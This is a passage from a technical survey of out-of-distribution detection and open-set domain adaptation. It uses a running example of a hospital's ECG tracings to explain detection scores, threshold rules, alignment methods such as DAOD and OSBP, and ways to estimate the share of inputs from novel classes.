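Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe this as confusing two kinds of uncertainty. MSP and entropy measure uncertainty about which known label is right, while detection requires a measure of uncertainty about whether any known label is right. The same confusion also causes the opposite error, rejecting inputs that belong to known classes. A tracing that is borderline between two known diagnoses can have equal logits and therefore an MSP of 0.5, the lowest value possible with two classes, so a detector based on MSP would reject it before almost any other input.

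Scores based on the representation avoid the softmax problem, but they can miss a novel class if the network ignores the features that distinguish it. Training favors features that separate the known classes from each other. If two known diagnoses differ only in rhythm, the network can ignore the shape of the waves without losing accuracy. If it does, an abnormality that changes only the shape gets the same representation as a known tracing. Every score in the table is a function of the representation, so no threshold on any of them can separate the two.

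Li and colleagues deliberately produced this failure. They trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks and used dogs as the novel class. Training did not require the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and their representations overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes of labelled photographs. To estimate how much information the networks' representations contained, they trained a linear classifier to separate known from novel inputs using the true labels. Even this classifier made errors on the harder novel datasets. They call this error irreducible, which is a little strong, since a non-linear classifier might do better on the same representations.

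A second experiment examined learned features that were irrelevant to the novel class. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one novel dataset made detection worse on others, so they can't be chosen in advance. This is a good reason to use unlabelled target data, which contain examples of the novel class that the detector will face.

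### How background shift breaks a threshold

Suppose that the maximum logit is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and that its mean is 10 for known tracings in the archive and 5 for novel tracings. The hospital sets its threshold at 6.7 so that the detector rejects 5% of known source tracings. The detector then also flags 80% of novel tracings.

Now the hospital's scanner blurs the known tracings slightly, and their mean score falls from 10 to 8. The novel tracings' scores don't change, so the detector still flags 80% of them, but it also flags 26% of the known tracings. With 900 known and 100 novel tracings, false alarms rise from 45 to 234, and the share of flagged tracings that are novel falls from 64% to 26%.

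Lowering the threshold to 4.7 would bring the false alarm rate back to 5%, but the detector would then flag only 44% of the novel tracings. The two distributions overlap more than before, so AUROC has fallen from 96% to 86%, and changing the threshold cannot raise it.

If the scanner lowered all scores by 2, including those of novel tracings, AUROC would stay at 96%. The old threshold would still reject 26% of the known tracings, but lowering it by 2 would restore the original error rates. A shift can therefore make the threshold wrong, worsen the ranking, or both, and AUROC measures only the ranking.

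### Ways of setting the threshold

A fixed threshold, such as OVANet's 0.5, needs no data to set. Using one assumes that a score means the same thing in every problem, which is false for MSP. With two known classes, MSP can't fall below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 never rejects anything, while with 100 classes the same threshold may reject many inputs.

Several other rules can be compared on the example above, after the shift in the known tracings:

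| Rule | Threshold | Known tracings rejected (of 900) | Novel tracings flagged (of 100) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 5% of source scores | 6.7 | 234 | 80 | Known inputs score the same in both domains |
| Otsu's split of the target scores | 7.6 | 375 | 90 | Two distinct groups, neither of them rare |
| Two normal distributions fitted to the target scores | 3.6 | 12 | 24 | Both groups exist and have the assumed shape |
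| Lowest 10% of target scores | 4.9 | 53 | 47 | α is known to be 10% |
| Lowest 5% of known target scores | 4.7 | 45 | 44 | Labels for some known target inputs |

The source quantile controls the false-alarm rate exactly if the scores of known inputs don't shift, but it provides no control once they do. It would still have the highest HOS in the table, 77%, if the classifier correctly diagnosed every known tracing it accepted. The extra false alarms barely lower HOS because it weights known and novel inputs equally.

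Otsu's method, from image processing, splits the target scores at the point *t* that maximizes $w_0 w_1 (m_0 - m_1)^2$, where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the fractions of inputs on each side of *t* and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are their mean scores. It always returns a split, even when there is only one group. If no tracing were novel and the scores were normally distributed, it would split at the mean and reject half of the known tracings. In the example, the novel group is small, and the method still mostly splits the known group in two.

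In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) use Otsu's method in a detector called DART. In their main tests, half of each batch is novel, which suits Otsu's method. They warn that very unbalanced batches can destabilize DART, but report reliable results with only 1% novel inputs after a special initialization.

Fitting two normal distributions uses more of the information in the scores. The threshold in the table is the point where a tracing is equally likely to come from either group, which minimizes the total number of errors. Because novel tracings are rare, this threshold accepts most of them as known. A hospital that considers a missed disease worse than a false alarm would choose a higher threshold from the same fitted curves. In the example, the two groups merge into a single peak, so a small error in the assumed shapes could considerably change the estimated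 share of novel tracings.

A rule that rejects a fixed fraction of inputs is unaffected if every score falls by the same amount, but it requires a value for α. Even with the right α, 53 of the 100 tracings it flags in the example belong to known classes. If there were no novel tracings, it would still reject 10% of the data.

A detector can also learn its boundary. OVANet learns one from the source classes, assuming that the gap between neighbouring known classes is a good guide to where a novel class begins. STA learns one from the target data. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* describes STA as measuring how similar each target input is to the source classes, then training a classifier with the most similar inputs as known examples and the least similar as unknown. This assumes that the least similar inputs are novel. If a few badly scanned tracings from known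 classes have the lowest similarity, STA trains on them as unknown.

*SmoothOperator* (2026) objects to estimated thresholds in general. It rejects an evaluation score that depends on one because the estimate requires a validation set and need not correspond to the real boundary between known and unknown classes in the target. A validation set made of source data has the same weakness as the source quantile.

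### Is a good closed-set classifier enough?

Vaze and colleagues made the best-known argument for simple scores, claiming that a classifier's ability to detect novel classes depends largely on its accuracy on the known ones. The correlation between closed-set accuracy and AUROC was 0.95 on the standard small benchmarks, with MSP and two versions of ARPL. On ImageNet, across several network architectures, it was 0.88 for novel classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within one family of networks, the correlation was almost perfect.

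They then trained better classifiers to test whether novelty detection would also improve. On TinyImageNet, a benchmark with 20 known and 180 novel classes, the published AUROC for MSP was 57.7%. Longer training, stronger data augmentation and label smoothing (training towards slightly less certain targets) raised it to 82.7%. Using the maximum logit as the score instead of MSP added only 0.3 points. With the same improved training, ARPL+CS and the maximum logit had average AUROCs within 0.03 points of each other over six benchmarks. Much of the apparent progress in detection methods had come from comparing them with poorly trained baselines.

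Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Better classifiers should be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a more reliable warning. But calibration is defined on inputs from the known classes and doesn't limit the confidence given to a novel input. Li and colleagues' network that couldn't tell dogs from cats shows how misleading confidence on novel inputs can be.

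The known classes in these benchmarks also didn't shift. Wang and colleagues extended the tests in 2024 and found the positive relation again on small datasets but an inverse one on large datasets. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier ImageNet result, because the new tests mainly compared training methods and the old ones architectures. But it does mean that raising accuracy without regard to method won't reliably improve detection.

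They also measured how much the scores change for images that are shifted but not novel. With an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the maximum logit separated ordinary photographs of known objects from artistic renditions of them better (AUROC 86.7%) than from photographs of novel classes (80.3% on an easy set and 75.1% on a hard one). A threshold set on photographs would therefore reject many images of known classes in a target domain of paintings.

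Researchers disagree about whether it is an error to flag shifted inputs from known classes. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats shifted inputs as ones to detect, because the network may be unreliable on them. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) defends this for shifts that make the task ill-posed, even though the labels haven't changed. A medical tracing too faded to read would be an example. The "full-spectrum" benchmark used in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts shifted inputs from known classes as known, which is also the rule in open-set adaptation. A detector that flags every scanned tracing would fail under that rule, even though it would do well if shifted inputs were supposed to be detected.

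Open-set adaptation needs a detector that is insensitive to shift but still reacts to novel classes, so a low score for detecting shifted inputs can be a good sign. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tested how well anomaly detectors detect such inputs. Many did reasonably well on corrupted ImageNet images, but their AUROC was only 55–62% on another image dataset, GenImage.

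Lee and colleagues tested whether detectors do both. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to known and novel images alike and measured how well each score still separated the two. The network was trained on ImageNet, and the results are averages over five novel datasets:

| Score | AUROC, clean images (%) | AUROC, corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9 | 72.8 |
| Maximum logit | 86.4 | 75.7 |
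| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 80.6 | 26.3 |
| DART | 96.1 | 89.1 |

The known and novel images are both corrupted here, so a uniform drop in the scores would have left AUROC unchanged. AUROC fell because the ranking got worse. At an AUROC of 26.3%, the Mahalanobis score usually ranked a known image as more novel than a novel one. Its class centres and covariance come from clean source images, which are a poor reference for corrupted ones. This reversal didn't occur with a different network trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, where the score's AUROC fell only from 70.0% to 59.2%.

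Even under corruption, known and novel inputs remained well separated along the line between their average representations, which Lee and colleagues computed using the true labels. DART estimates this line from the unlabelled target stream. It starts with a rough split by MSP, averages the representations on each side, reassigns inputs by their relative distance to the two averages, and updates the averages with each new batch. DART leaves the classifier unchanged, so its advantage over MSP comes from the target data.

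Chaudhari and colleagues found similar results on indoor and outdoor scenes from the SUN397 dataset. Background shift lowered AUROC from 0.84 to 0.71 for ARPL and from 0.88 to 0.80 for CAC, a source-only method based on distances to class anchors. They suggest that a classifier more robust to the shift would probably have detected the novel class better, which extends Vaze and colleagues' claim to shifted data. But higher accuracy did not always mean better detection. CAC classified 85% of the known target scenes correctly and had an AUROC of 0.80, while a method that also learned to tell source from target inputs classified only 75% correctly but had an AUROC of 0.91.

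## Aligning the known classes without absorbing the novel one

Many domain adaptation methods correct for background shift by alignment. They train a mapping from inputs to representations so that the source and target representations have similar distributions, and then apply one classifier to both. If the two domains have the same classes in similar proportions, this can remove background differences such as the effect of a hospital's scanner. But if the target has a novel class, matching the whole target distribution to the source gives the novel inputs representations similar to those of the known classes.

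Suppose that the archive has two diagnoses in equal shares and that each forms a cluster of representations. The hospital's tracings form three clusters. After a perfect alignment, half of the target representations must lie on each source cluster:

| Target cluster | Share of target tracings | Lands on diagnosis 1 | Lands on diagnosis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis 1 | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Diagnosis 2 | 40% | 0% | 40% |
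| Novel | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Total | 100% | 50% | 50% |

No rejection rule can repair this, because once the two distributions of representations are the same, any rule rejects the same fraction of both. A rule that rejects 5% of source tracings also rejects 5% of the hospital's, so it catches at most a quarter of the novel ones. Tracings with known diagnoses can also end up in the wrong cluster. If diagnosis 1 made up 60% of the target and diagnosis 2 only 20%, at least a sixth of the tracings with diagnosis 1 would have to land on the cluster for diagnosis 2.

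Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation: Theoretical Bound and Algorithm*, tested a nearest-neighbour classifier that can return "unknown", with and without transfer component analysis (TCA), which aligns the whole target distribution with the source. Alignment lowered known-class accuracy (OS\*) on all three benchmarks and absorbed the novel class on two of them. On PIE, a set of face photographs with 20 known and 48 novel people, OS\* fell from 46.4% to 26.2%, and the published OS values imply that UNK fell from about 80% to about 24%. On Office-Home, OS\* fell by about 3 points and the implied UNK fell from about 70% to 36%. On Office-31, OS\* fell by 5 points, but the implied UNK rose from about 36% to 62%.

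The obvious remedy is to align the source with only the target inputs from known classes, but which inputs those are is unknown.

### An error bound with a term for the novel class

Fang and colleagues' bound shows what a learner has to control. It applies when source and target share a feature space; a later section covers the version for different feature spaces. For a classifier *h* that can return any of the *k* known classes or "unknown",

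$$\frac{R_T(h)}{1-\alpha} \;\leq\; R_S(h) + 2\,d\bigl(P_{T,[k]}, P_S\bigr) + \Lambda + \Delta$$

On the left is the expected target loss $R_T(h)$, divided by the known share. The terms on the right are:

- $R_S(h)$ is the expected loss on the source, which the learner can estimate from its labelled data.
- $d(P_{T,[k]}, P_S)$ is the discrepancy between the inputs of the known classes in the two domains. It is the largest amount by which the average disagreement between two classifiers in *H* can change from one domain to the other: $\sup_{h,h' \in H} |E_{P_{T,[k]}}\,\ell(h(x),h'(x)) - E_{P_S}\,\ell(h(x),h'(x))|$.
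- $\Lambda = \min_{h' \in H}\,[R_S(h') + R_{T,[k]}(h')]$ is the lowest combined loss that any single classifier can reach on the source and on the known part of the target.
- Δ is the open-set difference, which estimates the loss on novel inputs.

The proof requires a symmetric loss that satisfies the triangle inequality, and a family *H* that contains the classifier that always returns "unknown".

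Alignment reduces *d* but can increase Λ. Suppose the mapping puts the hospital's tracings of diagnosis 1 on the archive's cluster for diagnosis 2, and those of diagnosis 2 on the cluster for diagnosis 1. If the two diagnoses are equally common in both domains, the distributions match perfectly and *d* is zero. But a classifier that labels a representation correctly in one domain labels it incorrectly in the other, so its error rates in the two domains add up to at least 1. The learner can't measure Λ without target labels, and most methods assume that it is small.

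The open-set difference uses a loss that the learner can compute without target labels. Let $U_T(h)$ be the average loss on the target when "unknown" counts as the right answer for every input, and $U_S(h)$ the same for the source. If the loss simply counts errors, these are the fractions of inputs that *h* accepts as known. Then

$$\Delta = \frac{U_T(h)}{1-\alpha} - U_S(h)$$

The link to the novel class takes three steps:

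1. The target is a mixture, so $U_T = (1-\alpha)\,U_{T,[k]} + \alpha\,R_{k+1}$. For novel inputs "unknown" really is the right answer, so their part is their true loss, $R_{k+1}$.
2. Subtracting $(1-\alpha)\,U_S$ from both sides leaves $\alpha\,R_{k+1} + (1-\alpha)\,(U_{T,[k]} - U_S)$ on the right.
3. If the known classes are aligned, *h* accepts the same fraction of them in both domains. The last bracket is zero, and $(1-\alpha)\,\Delta = \alpha\,R_{k+1}$.

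When the alignment is imperfect, the two sides of the last equation differ by at most *d*.

For example, suppose α is 10% and the model accepts 95% of the archive and 900 of the hospital's 1,000 tracings. The calculation gives 0.90 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.045, so the model accepts about 45 of the 100 novel tracings. This estimate requires no labels for the novel tracings, but it depends heavily on α. If α were estimated at 5% instead, the calculation would give 0.90 − 0.95 × 0.95, which is slightly below zero and would imply that the model accepts no novel tracings.

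Fang and colleagues built a method, DAOD (Distribution Alignment with Open Difference), on the bound. A nearest-neighbour rule first pseudo-labels each target input as a known class or "unknown". DAOD then fits a classifier that minimizes the source loss, the distance between the source and the target inputs pseudo-labelled as known classes, and a weighted open-set difference. This classifier assigns new pseudo-labels, and the cycle repeats ten times.

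DAOD had the highest average OS in their tests, at 85.3% on Office-31 with features from AlexNet, an early image network. But its weights were fixed in advance and, taken literally, imply a novel share of 50% on Office-31 and 37.5% on Office-Home and PIE, though 48 of the 68 people in PIE were novel. That may be partly why DAOD's implied UNK on PIE was only about 33%, compared with about 80% for the nearest-neighbour classifier without adaptation. This difference barely affects OS, because the novel people together count as one class out of 21.

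### When the open-set difference falls below zero

When the known classes are aligned, the true value of $(1-\alpha)\Delta$ can't be negative, because it is a share multiplied by a loss, but an estimate from a finite sample can be. Suppose $1-\alpha$ is 1%, and the model accepts 95% of known tracings and half of the novel ones. The true value is then about 0.005. In a sample of 1,000 tracings, the accepted fraction typically varies by about 0.007 in either direction by chance, so the estimate is negative about one time in four.

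Training makes the problem much worse because it minimizes the estimate. A deep network can memorize which training inputs came from which domain. If it accepts every archive tracing and rejects every hospital tracing, the calculation in the example with α = 10% gives 0 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.9. This corresponds to accepting −900 novel tracings, which is impossible, yet training favors this model even though it misclassifies all 900 known hospital tracings. With a loss that has no upper limit, such as cross-entropy, the estimate can keep falling.

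Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2020) observed this failure in *Bridging the Theoretical Bound and Deep Algorithms for Open Set Domain Adaptation*, on an Office-Home task with artistic images as the source and clip art as the target. The estimate quickly became strongly negative and accuracy dropped. They also show that the discrepancy *d* is at least −Δ, so a very negative difference means that the domains are far from aligned. More data would not always help, because if every hospital tracing contains marks of its scanner, a network can tell the domains apart on new data too. DAOD is less prone to this failure because it gives the subtracted source term a weight below 1, which guarantees that its objective has a unique minimum.

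Zhong and colleagues replace Δ with a version that cannot fall below a floor ε. The same network reached higher accuracy on that task with ε set to 0. The floor removes the reward for rejecting everything, but an estimate of zero doesn't show that the model has found the novel inputs.

### Open-set backpropagation

Saito and colleagues' method from 2018, OSBP, uses neither α nor an error bound. It has two networks. The generator turns an input into a representation, and the classifier turns the representation into *k* + 1 probabilities, of which the last, *p*, is the probability of "unknown". Saito and colleagues train both networks together, one small batch at a time:

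1. On source inputs, both networks minimize the ordinary cross-entropy loss $L_s$ for the correct known class. This also teaches the classifier to keep *p* low for inputs that resemble the source.
2. On target inputs, the classifier also minimizes an adversarial loss, with the target value *t* set to 0.5:

$$L_{adv} = -t \log p - (1-t)\log(1-p)$$

3. The generator minimizes $L_s - L_{adv}$, so it tries to make the adversarial loss as large as possible. A gradient reversal layer between the two networks flips the sign of this part of the gradient, which allows one backward pass to update both.

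The adversarial loss is lowest at *p* = 0.5, where it is 0.69, and rises in both directions, reaching 1.20 at 0.1 and 0.9. The classifier minimizes this loss, so it pulls *p* towards 0.5 for every target input. The generator maximizes the loss, either by lowering *p*, which moves the input towards the known classes, or by raising *p*, which rejects the input. If *t* were 1, the generator could only lower *p*, and it would match the whole target to the source.

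An input takes one option or the other depending on which side of 0.5 its *p* starts. The gradient of $L_{adv}$ with respect to the log-odds of "unknown" is *p* − *t*. After the reversal, *p* rises if it is above 0.5 and falls if it is below, and the log-odds change faster the further *p* is from 0.5. Suppose a blurred tracing of a known diagnosis starts at *p* = 0.55 and a novel tracing at 0.45, and the classifier stays fixed. After ten steps of size 1 on the log-odds, they are at 0.85 and 0.15. Both started slightly on the wrong side of 0.5, and training has made the classifier confident in both errors.

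In practice the classifier also changes, and inputs influence each other through the shared weights, so some of these errors disappear. OSBP depends on novel inputs resembling the source less than shifted known inputs do. On Office, Saito and colleagues found that OS was almost always higher than OS\*, which they took to mean that the model was rejecting many known images.

The value of *t* is also an assumption. Saito and colleagues used 0.5 in all their main experiments, and a smaller value puts more inputs on the rejecting side. *From Big to Small* makes the related criticism that this adversarial training requires a prior for the novel classes.

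### Keeping novel inputs out of the alignment

OSBP separates and aligns at the same time, so novel inputs influence the alignment from the start. STA and ROS separate first. STA then weights each target input in the alignment using its known-versus-unknown classifier, while ROS aligns only the images that its rotation score marks as known. Bucci and colleagues found that ROS was the only method they tested whose performance stayed steady as openness increased. One plausible reason is that its split doesn't rely on the classifier's confidence in a known class, which can be high for a novel image.

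A strict split discards information about doubtful inputs. UAN instead uses every input and gives each a weight. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* describes these weights as estimates of how transferable each input is, based on the classifier's output and evidence about which domain the input resembles. UAN uses the weights to train a domain discriminator adversarially.

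Weighting reduces the novel class's influence without removing it. If known target inputs have an average weight $w_k$ and novel ones $w_n$, the novel share that the discriminator effectively receives is

$$\frac{\alpha\, w_n}{\alpha\, w_n + (1-\alpha)\, w_k}$$

With α = 20%, $w_k$ = 0.9 and $w_n$ = 0.3, this is 7.7%. If both averages are 0.6, as they might be early in training, it is still 20%, so the weights have no effect.

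UADAL, the method in *Unknown-Aware Domain Adversarial Learning for Open-Set Domain Adaptation*, uses a domain discriminator with three classes: source, known target and unknown target. The generator learns to make the first two indistinguishable while keeping the third apart, which pushes novel inputs away from the known classes. An ordinary discriminator separates only source from target, so making the domains indistinguishable aligns the novel inputs too. Target inputs have no labels, so UADAL uses its two-component mixture model to estimate which target group each one belongs to. If the mixture puts blurred known tracings in the unknown group, the discriminator helps push them away as well.

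Another approach, optimal transport, treats each domain as a quantity of mass and finds the plan that moves the source mass onto the target inputs at the lowest total cost, where moving mass further costs more. In the standard version, every target input, including the novel ones, must receive exactly its share. In the three-cluster example, 20% of the mass must therefore go to the novel cluster. If moving one unit of mass costs 1 to the matching diagnosis and 10 to the novel cluster, the total cost is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8.

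*Open-Set Domain Adaptation via Target-Relaxed Optimal Transport* (Ren, Huang and Yan, 2026) relaxes the requirement on the target side only. All the source mass can then go to the two matching clusters, at a transport cost of 1, and the novel cluster can be identified by the fact that it receives almost none. The paper proves that the relaxation can reduce mismatches between known and novel classes, and its method allows the novel data to form several clusters. The method still relies on distance, so a novel abnormality would receive mass first if it were closer to diagnosis 1 than the hospital's own blurred tracings are.

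All of these designs mainly compare inputs, so they can make the swap described above, in which each diagnosis lands on the other's cluster. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation*, from August 2026, compares inputs and labels together. Its method, JAUA, minimizes a chi-square divergence over the known classes:

$$D = \sum_{y=1}^{k} \int \frac{P_S(x,y)^2}{P_T(x,y)}\,dx - 1$$

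With true labels, a swap would make this divergence very large, because the pairs of representation and label that are common in the source would hardly occur in the target. But JAUA has to use pseudo-labels for the target, and if the classifier gives the swapped tracings the labels of the clusters they land on, *D* is small again. The error bound behind JAUA also depends on guessed labels, because it contains the loss on the novel inputs, which a learner can compute only after guessing which inputs are novel. Fang and colleagues' open-set difference, by contrast, requires only α.

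### Adapting without the source data

A hospital may receive a trained model but not the patient data behind it. In this source-free setting, the learner can't compare source and target inputs directly. Two common starting points are SHOT and AaD. SHOT keeps the classifier fixed and adjusts the representation until the target predictions are confident and spread over the classes. AaD makes predictions agree among neighbouring inputs and differ elsewhere. Both are closed-set methods, but their open-set variants, SHOT-O and AaD-O, set aside inputs whose predictions have high entropy.

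LEAD (2024) detects novel classes from the part of the representation that the source classifier ignores. The logits depend only on the component of *z* in the span of the weight vectors $w_c$. LEAD splits *z* into this known component and an orthogonal remainder, and treats a large remainder as a sign of a novel class.

If a network has three features and the first two are its logits for two diagnoses, a known tracing at (5, 2, 0.5) and a novel one at (5, 2, 4) have the same logits, so MSP, entropy and the maximum logit can't separate them. The remainder can, because it is 0.5 for the known tracing and 4 for the novel one. LEAD also sets a separate boundary for each input instead of using one threshold. It fails if a new scanner enlarges the remainder for every tracing, or if the source network never encoded the feature that distinguishes the abnormality.

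Recall and Refine (RRDA) gives the classifier explicit classes for novel inputs. Nejjar, Dong and Fink (2024), in *Recall and Refine*, proceed as follows:

1. They pass the target inputs through the source network, add noise to the representations, and adjust these by gradient descent until the source classifier is as uncertain as possible about them. A second loss term keeps the points from collapsing into one.
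2. They keep the points whose entropy exceeds 0.75 log *k*. With two diagnoses, this means that neither has a probability above about 0.79. They group these points into several artificial novel classes, usually as many as there are known classes.
3. They create points for each known class in the same way, by making the classifier confident in that class.
4. They train a new classifier on all of these points, with outputs for both the known and the artificial classes.
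5. They adapt the model to the real target data with ordinary SHOT or AaD, as if the problem were closed-set. At test time, any artificial class counts as "unknown".

Like the entropy score, RRDA assumes that the source classifier is uncertain about novel inputs. But the previous section's novel tracing with an MSP of 0.953 would start well inside a known class, and only the last adaptation step could move it out.

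### Current results

The table gives average HOS in per cent. VisDA has 12 object classes, with synthetic images in one domain and real images in the other. ResNet-50 and ViT (a vision transformer) are the pretrained networks, or backbones, that the methods start from. ANNA is a 2023 method that does use the source data.

| Method | Setting | Backbone | Office-31 | Office-Home | VisDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
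| ANNA | Open-set | ResNet-50 | 88.6 | 70.7 | – |
| LEAD | Open-set, source-free | ResNet-50 | 90.3 | 67.2 | 74.2 |
| AaD + RRDA | Open-set, source-free | ResNet-50 | 94.4 | 66.9 | 68.4 |
| SHOT + RRDA | Open-set, source-free | ResNet-50 | 93.8 | 70.0 | 78.7 |
| AaD + RRDA | Open-set, source-free | ViT | – | 73.2 | 82.9 |
| SHOT + RRDA | Open-set, source-free | ViT | – | 73.0 | 78.9 |
| JAUA | Universal | ResNet-50 | 91.1 | 75.4 | 62.0 |

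The first six rows come from Nejjar and colleagues, who took the scores for ANNA and LEAD from earlier papers. The JAUA row isn't comparable with them, because in its universal setting the source also has classes that the target lacks. JAUA's reported scores, again with ResNet-50, are 58.1% on DomainNet and 89.4% on ImageCLEF. Its reported HOS is the highest among the methods it was compared with on all five datasets.

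Losing access to the source data seems to do little harm to performance on these benchmarks. SHOT with RRDA is within a point of ANNA on Office-Home and five points above it on Office-31. The backbone affects performance more than many differences between methods do. On VisDA, replacing ResNet-50 with ViT raised AaD with RRDA by 14.5 points and reversed the order of the two RRDA variants, so a ranking obtained with one backbone may not hold with another.

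Large failures on individual classes do not show in the averages. JAUA's average of 62.0% on VisDA was the best in its comparison, but its accuracy on novel images (UNK) was 52.6%, so it accepted almost half of them as known. Compared with SHOT-O, adding RRDA to SHOT with ResNet-50 raised accuracy on trucks from 17.9% to 74.3% but lowered it on motorcycles from 57.3% to 47.3%.

JAUA's settings came from a grid search on each dataset, and its HOS is sensitive to them. The confidence threshold for "unknown" ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 across the datasets. A hospital with no labelled novel tracings couldn't compute HOS to choose these settings.

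### How an early wrong split reinforces itself

Most of these methods use their current guess about which inputs are novel to train the model that makes the next guess, so an early error can become permanent. Suppose representations lie on a line, with the source at 0. The hospital has 700 clear known tracings at 1, 200 blurred known tracings at 4, and 100 novel tracings at 7. The learner splits them into known and unknown, averages each group, and reassigns every tracing to the nearer average.

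- If the first threshold is at 5, the known group has an average of 1.67 and the unknown group an average of 7. The midpoint is 4.33, so the blurred tracings stay in the known group. The split is correct and no longer changes.
- If the first threshold is at 3, the blurred tracings start in the unknown group. The averages are now 1 and 5, and the midpoint is 3. The blurred tracings stay in the unknown group, and this split doesn't change either.

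Both splits agree perfectly with their own pseudo-labels, so the procedure cannot detect that the second is wrong for 200 patients. Alignment then reinforces the wrong split. The mapping moves the accepted tracings from 1 to 0 and leaves the others in place, so the midpoint falls to 2.5, further from the blurred tracings at 4. The network also never learns to undo the blur, because the alignment includes no blurred tracings. The opposite error, accepting a novel tracing as known, also reinforces itself, because alignment moves the tracing towards a known class and the next classifier accepts it with more confidence.

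*Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* reviews several methods that try to keep novel inputs out of the alignment. ThDAN (2020) is based on the observation that known and novel inputs have similar weights early in training, so many novel inputs enter the alignment, and later training may not reverse the effect. It computes its threshold from the source data's average transferability and adds target inputs gradually. SSMM (2021) treats the inputs with the lowest entropy as known and those with the highest as novel, and pushes the two groups apart to limit the damage from inputs assigned to the wrong group.

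JAUA criticizes methods that, like DAOD, separate all inputs at once. It runs for up to 20 rounds and aligns more target inputs in each one. In round *t* of *T*, it takes the most confident inputs from each known class, up to *t*/*T* of the size of the largest predicted class. If the largest class has 200 inputs, the first of 20 rounds uses at most 10 per class. Every round assigns new pseudo-labels to the whole target set, so an input can change groups. This gradual selection helps when errors have low confidence. In the example with the blurred tracings, the first rounds would align only clear tracings, and the blurred ones would benefit only if the correction learned from the clear ones also worked for them.

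Nejjar and colleagues' experiments on Office-31 give more direct evidence about the source of the errors. When they trained the new classifier on real target representations selected by entropy, UNK was 79.8% and HOS was 86.5%, below SHOT-O's 88.2%. When they used the synthetic points instead, UNK rose to 91.9% and HOS to 93.8%, while OS\* hardly changed. Selecting by entropy probably introduced errors that the classifier then learned. On one task, AaD-O's HOS fluctuated during training, while RRDA's rose steadily and then levelled off.

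Pseudo-labels can also fail because a single "unknown" group may contain very different abnormalities, whose average resembles none of them. *COSDA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares each input with the known classes and with several virtual prototypes of unknown classes. This can prevent some errors caused by a poor average, but a group of blurred tracings could still match one of the unknown prototypes.

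In *Open-Set Domain Adaptation via Joint Error Based Multi-Class Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2024), Zhang, Westfechtel and Harada reject the two-stage approach, in which a heuristic picks out the novel inputs and closed-set adaptation follows. They argue that this approach allows no strict bound on the error, because the selected inputs differ from the true classes by an unknown amount. Their method trains end to end, using positive-unlabelled learning for the novel class and an objective that includes the joint error, the counterpart of Λ. In *A Theory of Learning Unified Model via Knowledge Integration* (2025), they extend the joint-error approach to several source domains and a few labelled target examples. Such labels could break the loop in the example, because if the cardiologist labels even a few of the blurred tracings with their known diagnosis, the second split no longer agrees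 with all the data.

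## Detecting a rare novel class by estimating its share

Several of the methods so far need a value for the novel share α, which a hospital rarely knows. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, introduced earlier as the case of a single known class, can estimate it. With several known classes, their source inputs are pooled into one labelled class, the positives, and the target inputs are the unlabelled mixture.

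In *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Lin (2018) calls estimating the shares in the mixture a key step. ECGs have too many variables for their distributions to be compared directly, so Lin first trains a classifier to tell positive inputs from unlabelled ones. The classifier outputs a single number per input, and these numbers are enough to estimate the share.

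### Estimating α when the known classes don't shift

Let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's probability that an input comes from the source. For a threshold *c*, let $q_S(c)$ be the fraction of source inputs with *f*(*x*) ≥ *c*, and define $q_T(c)$ and $q_{k+1}(c)$ in the same way for the target and for the novel inputs. If the known classes have the same distribution in both domains, the mixture formula gives

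$$\frac{q_T(c)}{q_S(c)} = (1-\alpha) + \alpha\,\frac{q_{k+1}(c)}{q_S(c)}$$

The method of smallest ratios from the discussion of label shift also applies here, because the ratio falls to its minimum, 1 − α, at any threshold that some source inputs reach but no novel inputs do. An earlier paper by Garg and others, *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (2021), therefore introduces best bin estimation (BBE), which looks for the smallest ratio. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) still uses BBE for this purpose.

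Suppose that 10% of the hospital's tracings are novel:

| Threshold *c* | Archive tracings at or above *c* | Novel tracings at or above *c* | All hospital tracings at or above *c* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 90% | 40% | 85% | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 7% | 63.7% | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 40% | 0% | 36% | 0.90 |

The learner has no access to the third column, but it can compute the ratio from the second and fourth. The smallest ratio is 0.90, so α is 10%. If some novel tracings had reached every threshold, the smallest ratio would have been higher and the estimate of α too low.

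With a finite sample, very high thresholds are unreliable. If only 10 of 1,000 archive tracings reach a threshold, about 9 of 1,000 hospital tracings should reach it too. If by chance only 6 do, the ratio is 0.6 and α seems to be 40%. BBE therefore adds a penalty that grows as fewer source inputs remain. With $n_S$ and $n_T$ held-out inputs from the two domains, it chooses the threshold that minimizes

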